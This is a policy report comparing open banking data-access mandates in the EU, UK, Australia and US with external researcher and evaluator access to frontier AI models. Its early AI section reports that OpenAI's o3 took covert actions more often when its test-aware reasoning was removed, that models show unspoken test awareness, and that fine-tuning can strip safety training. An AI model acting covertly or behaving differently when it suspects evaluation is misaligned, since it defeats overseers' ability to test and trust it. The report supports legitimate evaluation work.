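# Lessons from mandated open banking for external researcher access to frontier AI models

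## What are open banking and external access to frontier models?

Under open banking, banks share a customer's account data with outside firms that the customer has authorised, and sometimes let those firms start payments. The UK was the first country to put it into practice. *Open Banking, the UK Experience* (Land and Roberts, 2021) reports that around 60 jurisdictions had adopted it or were seriously considering it by 2021. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The leading developers mostly keep theirs on their own servers. External access, a newer subject than open banking, means that people outside the company can test or study the model. Developers have so far granted most of this access voluntarily, and several legislatures are now deciding whether to require it.

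### A budgeting app asks for a customer's transactions

A person with a current account, an investment account and a credit card at three separate institutions may want one budgeting app to show all the balances. (The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) uses nearly the same example.) The institutions hold the data, and the app has no relationship with any of them.

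The older solution is screen scraping. The app asks the customer for the username and password to each account, logs in as the customer, and copies the figures from pages the bank designed for people to read. Many apps leave this work to a data aggregator, an intermediary that connects to many banks and passes the data on. The customer consents by handing over a password, but the bank has not agreed to the access and may not know that a third party is involved.

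Scraping spread because it needs no cooperation from the bank. In *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees this market in the US, credits scraping with the quick growth of open banking. It estimates that at least 100 million consumers had authorised a third party to access their accounts by 2022.

A password gives the scraper access to the whole account, not just the transactions, and in some services the scraper can act on the account as well as read it. The Australian Treasury's *Screen scraping* (2023) adds that customers may not know how to end the arrangement, and that those who disclose a password may lose their protection against unauthorised payments. However, the Treasury knew of no large data breach at a scraping company at the time. Scraping may also stop working when a bank adds a second login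 step, such as a code sent to a phone.

In 2015, Britain's six largest banks tried an intermediate approach, letting customers download a file of their transactions from the bank's website and upload it to an app. Land and Roberts, who were at the UK competition authority, recall that the software did not work on Apple devices and that very few people used it.

The modern solution is a dedicated application programming interface (API), which the bank builds for third parties and keeps separate from its customer website. An API is a documented way for one computer system to request data from another. The app, or its aggregator, sends a request to the interface. The customer approves the request, typically by logging in with the bank directly, so the app never sees the password. The bank then checks the request and returns the data in a form that software can read.

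The US rule also makes consent more exact. The app must show the customer the key terms, certify that it will take only the data it reasonably needs, and obtain a signed authorisation, which lapses after a year unless the customer renews it. An aggregator may handle these steps, but the app stays responsible for them. A bank cannot meet its own duty under the rule by letting apps scrape.

Moving from screen scraping to a dedicated interface gives the bank more control over access. A scraper can collect anything the customer can see, while an app using a dedicated interface can collect only the data the bank has put there, and depends on the bank's systems to deliver it quickly and reliably.

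Four legal regimes did most to bring such interfaces about or to shape the debate over them:

- The EU adopted its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) in 2015 and applied it from January 2018; Article 67, *Rules on access to and use of payment account information*, gives customers the right to use account information services, which may act only on the customer's explicit consent.
- The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made its order on 2 February 2017, and the CMA's *Directions for RBS 2017* (2017) summarise the core of it: the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland had to adopt an open API standard.
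- Australia's Consumer Data Right, a data-sharing law designed for the whole economy, started with banking in July 2020, according to the DRCF's *Smart Data Frameworks* (2026), a comparative review from a forum of UK regulators.
- Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act dates from 2010, but the CFPB finalised a rule under it only in October 2024, and Chopra, in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, called the section "essentially a dead letter" until then.

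### An evaluator asks what a model can do

An evaluator is an organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, that tests models independently of their developer, usually by agreement. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists such tests among the ordinary work of evaluators. The quality of the answer depends on what the developer lets the evaluator access.

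At minimum, a developer can let an outside evaluator send questions to the model and read its outputs, which is called black-box access. If the model refuses to help, that is weak evidence of safety, because the model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the exchange. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to tell these apart without looking inside the model. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse, switch off the filters, or show the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before its answer.

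Even so, queries can miss failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a hundred attempts have only about a one-in-ten chance of producing it. It is also impossible to try every prompt. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries can show that a failure exists, but a finite number of them cannot guarantee that there is none.

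Testing has also become harder as models have grown more capable, because recent models often recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, meaning hidden steps towards goals its developer did not intend. When researchers removed the passages of reasoning in which the model noted that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo is an evaluator, so it has a stake in arguing for more access for evaluators. But the experiment supports its point, because it required editing the model's reasoning, which queries alone do not allow.

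Logs record what people asked the model, what it reasoned, answered and did, and what monitoring systems flagged. Logs from the developer's own tests could show that staff had already obtained a dangerous answer, or that they had barely tried. Charnock and colleagues argue for access to full test transcripts because they help distinguish a real limit of the model from inadequate testing. A developer can also offer much less. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful but leaves the evaluator taking the company's word. Logs of everyday use can help show whether real users are seeking dangerous answers and whether the safeguards catch them.

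The next level, grey-box access, gives some view of the model's internals. A language model produces text piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. An evaluator who can read those probabilities can directly estimate how likely a short dangerous answer is, instead of asking the same question a thousand times and counting how often that answer appears. Activations, which lie deeper in the model, are the intermediate numbers it computes between a question and an answer. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect patterns in them that correspond to a particular idea.

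A probe could indicate to our evaluator that the model has taken the question for a test, even if the model doesn't write this. Anthropic did this with its Mythos Preview model, and Apollo Research reports the result as 6.5% for unspoken awareness of a test and 0.8% for awareness the model stated. Internals can sometimes support a negative finding too. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no probe can tell from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. Casper and colleagues caution that the methods are imperfect and still developing.

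Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can therefore train the refusals away and repeat the original question. If the model now gives competent instructions, the refusals were hiding a capability. If it still fails, the evaluator has a much better reason to think it lacks the capability. This matters even if the developer never intends to release a version without refusals, because a thief who copied the model could retrain it the same way.

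The last kind of access is to the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Full access to them, called white-box access, allows everything described so far except reading the logs. It also lets the evaluator compute gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. Software can use gradients to search systematically for prompts that defeat the safeguards, whereas a human tester would have to guess. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can run the model at any time without the developer being able to monitor it, and so can anyone else who obtains that copy.

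These colour labels come from software testing, and people use them inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for evaluators who can also change the training objective. They class raw chains of thought as black-box, while Hurel and colleagues class them as grey-box. Logs don't fit on the scale because they concern a model's history rather than its internals. Casper and colleagues coined "outside-the-box" access for background material of this sort, such as documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. A statute that granted "grey-box access" without defining it would leave the scope of that access open to dispute.

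### Using a model without holding it

An evaluator can do much of this without possessing the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the general idea its name. Shevlane observes that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer who hands over the file cannot take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on or retraining it. If the developer instead keeps the file and lets people use the tool through an interface, the developer can set conditions, monitor use and withdraw permission later. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

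The original concern was how to release AI products safely to general users, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example, although Shevlane did suggest that academics might study a private model's workings at arm's length. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, applied the idea to outside research. They reviewed the literature and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that lack of access often held work back, but that the kind of access needed varied greatly between research areas. They proposed a "research API", an interface built for studying models, which is about the closest equivalent in the AI literature to a bank's dedicated interface.

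### Evaluators and independent researchers

The evaluator in this example works under an agreement with the developer, which typically sets the scope, confidentiality terms and dates. The evaluator may also see the model before the public does. Independent researchers, whether individuals or groups, choose their own questions and are not engaged by the developer. They have no such agreement or early access, and often have only an ordinary customer account.

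Relying on that account leaves researchers in a weak position, because testing whether a model will produce harmful material can look very much like trying to obtain it. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn that the risk of losing an account may deter many researchers altogether. Developers' published rules often do not make clear which tests they allow. Outsiders working this way have still found problems. The same paper includes the case of an artist who discovered that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem".

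Hurel and colleagues use "third-party" for both evaluation companies and independent researchers, which obscures the difference between them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted evaluators "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for independent researchers, who, it suggests, tend to be overlooked in policy discussions.

The two groups need different things from a law. A right for approved evaluators to inspect activations would not help the artist. If a law only barred developers from suing or suspending people who test in good faith, the artist would be safer, but the evaluator still couldn't fine-tune the model. Legislatures can mandate access for researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data, as the NTIA, a US government agency, notes in *AI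 System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) want legal protection to cover both auditors and independent researchers.

Some outsiders want to use a model rather than study it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats cybersecurity defenders as a separate group for this reason. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* argues that safety groups should have access to developers' best internal models to speed up their own research. For these users, fast, affordable access with few refusals may matter more than seeing the model's internals.

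An access mandate, in banking or in AI, forces a firm to open something valuable to outsiders it did not choose, but the firm still controls the quality of what it opens. The question is how far what lawmakers and regulators learned from this problem in banking can guide those now writing rules for frontier models.

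## How did open banking laws define who could get which data?

A law that makes banks share data has to settle which firms must share, which data they must supply, who may request it, who must authorize the request, and what the data will cost. PSD2, the UK order, Australia's Consumer Data Right and the 2024 US rule all rely on the customer's consent and set the price at or near zero. They differ widely on which firms and data they cover and who may make requests, and a few words in a definition can decide whether an app gets any data.

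| | PSD2 (EU) | UK order | Consumer Data Right (Australia) | 2024 US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which firms** | Every provider of payment accounts, whatever its size | The nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland | Banks first, then energy companies and non-bank lenders, as the minister designates each sector | Banks, credit unions, card issuers and payment firms; the smallest banks and credit unions are exempt |
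| **Which data** | Payment accounts the customer can reach online (Articles 66 and 67) | Personal and business current accounts (Article 14) | Products listed in the rules, including savings accounts and mortgages | Consumer deposit accounts, credit cards and payment services (§ 1033.111) |
| **Who may ask** | Licensed or registered providers | Authorised third parties, including other banks | Firms accredited by the competition regulator | Any third party that completes the authorisation steps |
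| **On whose authority** | Customer's explicit consent | Customer's consent | Customer's express consent, for up to 12 months | Customer's signed authorisation, for up to a year |
| **At what price** | No price stated for account data; free in practice | Free | Free for data the rules require | Free |

PSD2 also applied in the UK alongside the order, through the Payment Services Regulations 2017, so smaller British banks had to give third parties access too. For the nine largest banks, the order added a common standard and a deadline. The CMA's official case page, *Retail banking market investigation*, gives that deadline as 13 January 2018 and records exceptions to the order for particular brands, such as HSBC Private Banking.

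### Three ways to draw the boundary

PSD2, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), ties access to what the customer can already do online. Under Article 67, customers have the right to use an account information service, the legal name for something like a budgeting app, only if they can access the account online. Article 36 of the directive's technical rules, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, requires the bank to give the app the same information the customer would get by asking the bank directly, except for "sensitive payment data".

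Article 4 of the directive, in the EUR-Lex text, limits that exception to data that someone could use to commit fraud, such as passwords. Without this limit, a bank might have withheld almost any data by calling it sensitive. The account owner's name and the account number do not count as sensitive when an authorised third party requests them.

A boundary of this kind is easy to check, because a regulator can log in as a customer and compare the two sets of data. It also updates automatically, since third parties gain access to any information the bank adds to its website. But a bank that shows its customers less also has to share less with third parties, who can't get any data the bank holds but never displays. This drawback would be severe for AI, because a law that promised researchers whatever an ordinary customer can see would give them black-box access with the filters on, and no logs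 except their own.

The US statute, Section 1033, covers information in the bank's "control or possession", whether or not the customer can see it. The exceptions include confidential commercial information (such as the algorithm behind a credit score), data collected to prevent fraud, and anything the bank cannot retrieve in the ordinary course of business. The CFPB narrowed the coverage further in its 2024 rule, mainly to transactions, costs, charges and usage. It said it wanted to prioritise some of the most beneficial uses and build on what banks could already do.

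In Australia, the minister designates a sector, and the rules then list the products and types of data within it. Anyone can check what the list covers, but a new product is not covered until someone amends the rules.

### One savings balance, two answers

Suppose a customer can see her savings account on her phone and withdraw the money at any time, but only by moving it to her own current account. She asks a budgeting app to show the balance.

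Under PSD2, even a licensed app with her consent has a right to access only a "payment account". Article 4 defines this as an account used for payment transactions, which it defines as placing, transferring or withdrawing funds. On a plain reading, her savings account qualifies, since she places money in it and withdraws it.

The Court of Justice of the EU read the definition more narrowly in case C-191/17, decided in October 2018. An Austrian consumer body had sued the online bank ING-DiBa over accounts much like this one, under PSD2's predecessor, which contained the same definition. The court held that a payment account must let the customer directly pay third parties or receive payments from them. An account that works only through the customer's current account is therefore not a payment account, so the bank may refuse the app's request. The app would then have to leave the balance out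 or negotiate a contract for it.

The answer would probably change if the bank let her pay a bill straight from the savings account, although the account might look the same to her. Under the UK Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, flexible savings accounts can be payment accounts, so a bank would have to check what each account allows. The CMA's order would not help her because it covers only current accounts.

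The same request would succeed under the US rule as written. Section 1033.111 covers any account that falls under Regulation E, an older rule on electronic transfers that explicitly includes savings accounts. The balance is on the US rule's list of covered data, so a bank above the size threshold would have to supply it. The Australian rules also list savings accounts by name. In both countries, coverage doesn't depend on whether she can pay a third party from the account.

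In Europe, the word "payment" limited which account data third parties could get, because PSD2 is a law about payments. Its drafters included the right to data as part of regulating payment services. A customer who wants to see all her money in one place has no particular interest in whether an account counts as a payment account.

Broader regimes also leave out some products. The US rule excludes mortgages and car loans, though the Australian one includes mortgages. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2021) maps these differences using government policies collected by hand for 168 countries. By October 2021, 80 of the governments had taken at least some step towards open banking and 49 had adopted their main policies. Among the regimes that had decided whether to make data sharing mandatory, 88% required it of banks. Singapore, Malaysia and Russia were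 among those that encouraged sharing without requiring it.

Every regime in the study covered at least transaction accounts, which the study defines to include current accounts, credit cards and digital wallets. Only about a third also covered products such as savings, investments and loans. In Europe and Central Asia, 3% of regimes did so, compared with 90% elsewhere. These percentages count each EU country separately, so the European figure mostly reflects one directive copied into many national laws. It shows how widely a single definition can spread, but is weak evidence that dozens of governments each considered including savings accounts and decided against it.

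Of the regimes in the study that had decided what third parties could do with an account, 95% had policies that covered starting payments as well as reading data. Australia began with reading only, but a reform in August 2024 added what its officials call action initiation. According to the DRCF, this lets customers instruct an accredited firm to make payments, switch providers, or open and close accounts.

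### Access without the bank's agreement

PSD2 prevents banks from making third-party access conditional on a contract. Otherwise, a bank could undermine the right to data by refusing to sign, taking a year to negotiate, or including a price or a list of forbidden uses in the terms. Article 67(4) provides that an account information service may not depend on a contract between the provider and the bank, and Article 66(5) does the same for services that start payments. Recital 93 adds that the bank may not require third parties to use a particular business model, whether based on direct or indirect access.

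However, the bank would have used the contract to establish who was connecting, whether they were competent, and who would pay if something went wrong. PSD2 has to provide for all of this by other means.

Regulators check a firm's competence through licensing. Under Article 5, an applicant gives its national regulator a business plan with a three-year budget, along with descriptions of its governance, security incident handling and plans for keeping the service running. A firm that initiates payments needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 of initial capital, while one that only reads data can register under a lighter procedure in Article 33, with no minimum capital.

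Both kinds of firm must hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. For a firm that only reads data, Article 5(3) requires cover for its liability to the bank or the customer for unauthorised access to, or use of, account information. Without insurance, a small app could cause losses far larger than it could repay, and the bank might have to bear them. A customer can always claim the refund for an unauthorised payment from her own bank, even if a third party started the payment. If the third party was at fault, the bank must then recover the money from it.

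Article 67 requires the third party to identify itself to the bank in every session. Under Article 34 of the delegated regulation, it does this by presenting a qualified digital certificate, signed by an approved issuer, that contains its authorisation number, its role and the name of its regulator. The bank's computer can then recognise a licensed firm that the bank has never dealt with.

The UK and Australia also put a public authority in charge of admitting firms. In Australia, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission accredits firms and keeps a public register of them.

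The US rule has no such licence. Any firm that obtains the customer's signed authorisation in the required form becomes an "authorised third party". Section 1033.321 therefore leaves some vetting to the bank, which may refuse a third party over a specific risk, such as poor data security, if it applies the same standard to everyone. This saves the cost of a licensing system, but it lets a bank help decide whether a possible competitor gets access. Anyone drafting an AI mandate faces the same choice, because if no public body decides which evaluators are fit to have access, the developer probably will.

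### Limits on what third parties may do

PSD2, the Australian scheme and the US rule all tie the data to a purpose the customer has chosen. Under Article 67 of PSD2, the third party may access only the accounts the customer has designated and the transactions on them. It may use or store the data only for the service the customer explicitly requested.

The US limits are more detailed. The CFPB decided that targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of data are never reasonably necessary to provide another product, so an app cannot bundle them into a budgeting service. If a customer withdraws her authorisation, the app must tell the bank, any data aggregator and anyone else it has given the data to. It must also stop collecting data, and it may keep what it already has only if that data is still needed to provide the requested service. Anyone who receives the data from the app must first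 agree by contract to specified obligations.

In Australia, customers choose which types of data to share and for how long. The DRCF reports that they then get a receipt recording what they agreed to, and that a separate privacy regulator enforces 13 binding privacy safeguards.

Limits like these suit a service whose needs are clear in advance, such as a budgeting app that needs transactions. An independent researcher often cannot name the data that will matter before looking at some of it, so a purpose rule copied from banking could rule out exploratory work. In banking, each record also belongs to somebody's account, so the account holder is the obvious person to give permission, whereas no single customer could authorise an evaluator to examine a model's weights.

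### The price of access

The US rule explicitly prohibits fees for consumer and third-party access. Article 67 of PSD2 doesn't mention fees for account data, and only bars banks from treating third parties' requests differently without an objective reason. Under Article 66, which covers payments, a bank may not charge more for a payment ordered through a third party than for one the customer orders directly, unless it has an objective reason. Banks and regulators have generally taken the required access to be free, a fairly natural inference from the ban on demanding a contract. In Australia, data that the rules require banks to share is free, but banks may charge for data they share voluntarily.

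Babina and colleagues give the economic case for regulating the price of access. Each bank is the only holder of its customers' records, so a bank free to sell access would probably charge a markup, and too little data would be shared. This argument supports capping the price more than setting it at zero, because a bank that earns nothing from its interface has little reason to make it better than the law requires. The European Commission seems to have accepted part of this objection. In 2023 it proposed a separate Financial Data Access regulation, which would extend sharing to savings, investments and other products and let data holders ask for reasonable compensation. A later fight over fees in the US helped stall the 2024 rule.

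### Size and starting dates

Building an interface costs a small bank more per customer than it costs a large bank, so lawmakers have exempted small banks or given them more time. The UK order named nine banks and gave them all the same deadline for sharing current account data. Australia started with its four largest banks and brought in most of the others a year later, from July 2021.

The US rule has the longest staircase. Section 1033.121 sets these dates for banks and credit unions, by total assets:

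| Total assets | Compliance date in the 2024 rule |
|---|---|
| $250 billion or more | 1 April 2026 |
| $10 billion to $250 billion | 1 April 2027 |
| $3 billion to $10 billion | 1 April 2028 |
| $1.5 billion to $3 billion | 1 April 2029 |
| More than $850 million, up to $1.5 billion | 1 April 2030 |
| $850 million or less | Exempt |

Starting with the largest banks covers most customers quickly and lets smaller banks learn from them. But customers' rights then depend on which bank they use. A long phase-in also gives opponents more time to get the rule changed before it applies to them, and in the US the rule stalled before the first stage took effect.

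### The EU's replacement for PSD2

The EU is about to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, alongside a third directive (PSD3) that deals mainly with licensing. Because PSD2 is a directive, each member state had to write it into national law, whereas the new access rules will apply directly, in the same words, in every member state. The official text of the final compromise is the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which officials sent to member states' representatives on 17 April.

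Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, conclude that third parties keep their right of access to payment accounts under PSD3 and the PSR, on clearer technical and contractual terms. The main change is in how they get access. Under PSD2, a bank could build a dedicated interface or let third parties use an adapted version of its customer website. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a law-firm summary, reports that the dedicated interface becomes mandatory, with some exceptions. Banks must also give customers a dashboard for managing the permissions they have granted.

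In its original proposal, from June 2023, the Commission addressed what it thought had gone wrong by listing prohibited obstacles and dropping the general duty to maintain a permanent fallback alongside the dedicated interface. It also wrote the Court of Justice's test into the definition of a payment account, so an account would qualify only if the customer could use it to send money to third parties and receive money from them. Under that definition, the customer with the savings account would still be refused, and her bank would no longer need a court judgment to justify the refusal.

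The regulation was close to adoption in late 2026 but was not yet law. Negotiators had reached a deal in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the deal on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Later that month, the committee's chair sent the agreed texts to the member states in a letter the Council published as the *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026).

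The Council then adopted its formal position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to its voting record (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). At the start of November, Parliament still had to hold its second reading, with signature and publication to follow.

The law-firm summary puts the main start date 21 months after the regulation enters into force. *Ue*, a report on the Council vote by the Italian news agency Radiocor, says the measures will phase in between 18 and 21 months after publication. If the regulation is published in early 2027, most of the new access rules will begin to apply in late 2028, more than ten years after PSD2 did.

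## Who wrote, paid for and governed the technical standards?

None of the laws described so far contains enough detail for a programmer to build a working interface. A law can entitle a customer to share her transactions, but somebody still has to write a technical standard that specifies how to represent a transaction as data, how the bank checks that she agreed, and how much warning apps get before the bank changes its software.

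The UK ordered its nine largest banks to pay for a body to write a technical standard. Most other British current account providers adopted the standard too, although the order did not cover them. But the body cost over seven times the original estimate, and the man in charge resigned after an investigation into its management. The EU left the writing of standards to industry groups, Australia gave it to a public body, and the US chose to endorse a private body.

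### What a standard has to settle

Suppose the budgeting app reads a £3 coffee purchase. The UK standard gives the amount as 3.00 and uses a separate field to mark it as money going out. The standard from the Berlin Group, an initiative of European banks and payment firms, gives the amount as -3.00. An app built for one format and connected to the other could show the coffee as income. A standard therefore has to fix the name, format and meaning of every data field, including details such as whether a pending payment appears in the list.

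A technical standard also has to specify the login flow. In a redirect, the third party's app sends the customer to her bank's website or app, where she approves the request before returning. In a decoupled flow, she approves it on another device. In an embedded flow, she types her bank login details into the third party's app, which forwards them to the bank. Each flow needs different screens and code.

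Once the customer approves, the bank issues a token, a string of characters that the app attaches to each request in place of a password. The standard's security profile governs how the bank issues the token and how long it lasts. It can also tie the token to the app's digital certificate, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it.

A firm may lose its licence after it receives the certificate, so a bank can also consult a directory of authorised firms. In the UK, the body that writes the standard also runs the directory. The directory listed more than 300 providers, according to *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (Baker, 2022), an official review of the UK programme. The same body also helped new firms connect to the banks. The order did not require this service, but the CMA reported in 2021 that many participants thought it fundamental.

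App developers also need a test environment, a copy of the interface filled with invented customers, so that their mistakes don't affect real ones. The EU's technical rules require banks to open one six months before an interface launches. The rules also require three months' notice of most changes, because a bank that renames one field without warning can break every connected app. An evaluator would have a similar problem if an AI developer replaced a model halfway through a test.

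### One standard or many

Suppose 300 third parties each want to connect to nine banks. If every bank designs its own interface, the third parties must write 2,700 connections in total. If all nine banks follow one standard, each third party writes one connection and reuses it, for a total of 300.

The real saving is smaller, because even with a common standard a third party has to register with each bank, test against its system and work around its peculiarities. Without a standard, many third parties would pay a data aggregator to write the connections for them. This spreads the cost but adds another firm that handles the customer's data and can raise its prices. Small third parties have the most to gain from a single standard, since a large firm can afford a team to maintain dozens of connections.

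A single standard also has a drawback. A bank or third party that wants a new feature has to persuade everyone else or wait for whoever controls the standard to add it, which gives them a reason to compete for control.

### Nine banks and a Trustee

The idea for a British standards body came from a working group that the Treasury set up in 2015. The CMA was then investigating why the older, larger banks faced so little competition, and its inquiry group took up the proposal in the second half of the investigation. The banks incorporated the body in October 2016, before the CMA had finished its order. Its legal name is Open Banking Limited (OBL), but most documents from the period call it the Open Banking Implementation Entity.

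Article 10 of the order required the nine banks to create and fund this body, which had to publish its standards free of charge. The banks proposed its budget and governance, and the CMA approved them. The standard for public information, such as product terms, was due by 31 March 2017, and the standard for customers' transactions and payments was due in January 2018.

The banks also had to appoint an Implementation Trustee, subject to the CMA's approval. The Trustee proposed a timetable and a list of what the banks had to build, and both became binding once the CMA agreed. A steering group let the banks and others comment, but it could not overrule the Trustee.

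This arrangement separated paying for the standard from controlling it. That mattered because the largest banks might have an incentive to slow open banking, as the CMA acknowledged in 2021. The same conflict of interest would arise if AI developers paid for a body that set the terms of access to their models.

A dispute in 2020 shows how the Trustee's power worked. The Trustee invited more than 500 organisations to comment, received over 70 submissions, and then proposed a final set of requirements. One would let shops send refunds through open banking. Some respondents objected that the order did not cover refunds and certain other payment features.

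The CMA rejected this argument in its *Notice of approval of certain changes and requirement for additional changes*. It held that the order was deliberately broad, and that making and receiving payments is integral to a current account. It amended seven items in the proposal, and told the Trustee to check the data security of the chosen refund method with the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator. The banks' trade association, UK Finance, asked for a pause of at least three months because of the pandemic. The CMA instead let individual banks defer work if they could show they lacked the capacity to do it.

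Baker concluded that a broad order was the most practicable approach. The technology was new, a detailed order might have needed repeated amendment, and the CMA had a six-month statutory deadline for making the order. But the broad order left more room than a detailed one would have for disagreement about what the banks had to do and when the work would be finished. The CMA approved revised timetables in November 2017, July 2018 and May 2020.

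### From £20 million to £150 million

In 2016 the CMA estimated that the body and its Trustee would cost the industry no more than £20 million. By 2021 funding OBL had cost more than £150 million. Neither figure includes what the banks spent building their own interfaces.

The two totals cover different periods, which makes the overrun look somewhat worse than it was. The estimate assumed about two years of work at roughly £10 million a year, whereas the £150 million covers about five years, or £30 million a year. The annual cost was therefore about three times the estimate. Part of the increase paid for requirements that the estimate left out.

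Some of those involved thought from the start that the timetable was unrealistic. The CMA had aligned it with PSD2's deadline, and the inquiry group assumed that the Trustee could ask for more time. Baker thought that better advice on large banking IT projects, and on setting standards among firms with competing interests, would have exposed some of the design's weaknesses in advance.

### The 2021 investigation

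Alison White began an independent investigation in September 2020, after a whistleblower complained about OBL and its leaders. She had experience of corporate governance and no previous connection with the organisations involved. The CMA's *Update on Open Banking* of 1 October 2021 reported her finding that inaction and failures by OBL's leaders had allowed a culture of bullying and intimidation to prevail. She also found that OBL had failed to manage conflicts of interest properly, but she found no evidence that anyone had exploited them for private gain.

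White concluded that the Trustee, Imran Gulamhuseinwala, had not met the order's requirement to ensure that OBL was properly managed. Gulamhuseinwala resigned, and the CMA nominated Charlotte Crosswell to replace him. White also held the CMA and the nine banks (the CMA9) responsible, and wrote that OBL's governance "clearly fell down the cracks between the CMA and the CMA9".

Nobody had clear responsibility for overseeing OBL. The Trustee chaired and managed it, and also monitored whether the banks were obeying the order. For most of Gulamhuseinwala's tenure as Trustee, OBL had a board of two, and the Trustee had no formal reporting line to the CMA.

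The banks had a duty to use their "best endeavours" to make OBL follow its agreed arrangements, but they had no obvious part in running it beyond funding it and attending the steering group. They also had no formal way to raise complaints with senior people at the CMA.

The CMA supervised the technical work but not the company. Its core team had three to six people, all with other duties, and no dedicated project manager. The CMA's executives and board paid little attention until mid-2020. In late 2019 the Trustee recommended appointing a non-executive director, an outsider who would scrutinise management, to the company's board. CMA staff decided that such a change did not belong in the project timetable, and did not pass the recommendation on to their executives.

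Baker found the CMA's handling of technical decisions under the same arrangement generally robust, and credited the flexible order with much of the success in delivering the standard. This suggests the Trustee's authority over the banks was not the main mistake. The CMA could have kept that authority and still put a proper board above the Trustee.

### What the Lessons Learned Review recommended

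Baker was herself a non-executive director of the CMA, and her terms of reference covered the CMA's own conduct. She therefore made no findings about the banks and did not apportion blame to individuals. She made seven recommendations, using "remedy" for any measure the CMA imposes to fix a market:

1. When the CMA's board opens an investigation, it should consider how long a complex remedy might last, how it would end and what could go wrong.
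2. The CMA should set out how its board and executives will oversee a remedy after the inquiry group hands it over.
3. The inquiry group should plan for delivery while it designs the remedy, including monitoring, staffing and checks on those in charge.
4. If a remedy creates a new body, the CMA should make sure that someone has settled its purpose, funding, governance, reporting lines and rules on conflicts of interest.
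5. The project plan should include formal review points, especially where the scope, cost or timescale is likely to change.
6. The CMA should staff the delivery phase adequately, name the decision-makers and report risks regularly to its executives.
7. The CMA should study how a complex remedy worked in practice and learn from the results.

Mandatory review points might have made the most difference. By July 2018 it was clear that the project would be longer and larger than planned, but no rule required anyone to reconsider arrangements designed for a small, temporary organisation.

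### Three other designs

The EU, Australia and the US each avoided creating a body quite like OBL.

| | Who writes the standard | Who pays | Must banks use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | OBL, under a Trustee | The nine largest banks | Yes, for the nine |
| **EU** | Industry groups, such as the Berlin Group | Mainly the industry | No, banks can choose among standards |
| **Australia** | A government-appointed chair, supported by a public standards body | Government | Yes |
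| **US, under the 2024 rule** | Private bodies that the CFPB recognises | The bodies' members | No, but using it counts as evidence of compliance |

The EU's technical rules set requirements for bank interfaces, such as secure communication and performance as good as the bank's own customer website, but do not prescribe a single set of data fields. Many banks followed the Berlin Group's standard, while France and Poland developed their own. Leaving the data fields open spared the EU the cost of running a central body and let banks build on their existing systems.

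Third parties bore much of the resulting cost. Even two banks that followed the Berlin Group's standard could require different code, because the standard offered a choice of login flows. And when an interface worked badly, no European body had the Trustee's power to order a common fix.

In Australia, a Data Standards Chair makes the standards with help from the Data Standards Body, which started within the national science agency and later moved to the Treasury. The standards have legal force. The body develops them in public, so anyone can read a proposal and object to it. Australia could reuse much of the banking work when it extended data sharing to energy.

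This design made clear who was publicly accountable for the standard and didn't depend on money from the banks. But taxpayers had to fund it, and small banks had to follow the same detailed standards as large ones and pay for each revision. It also split the work among several public bodies, with the Treasury handling the rules, the Data Standards Body the technical detail and the competition regulator accreditation.

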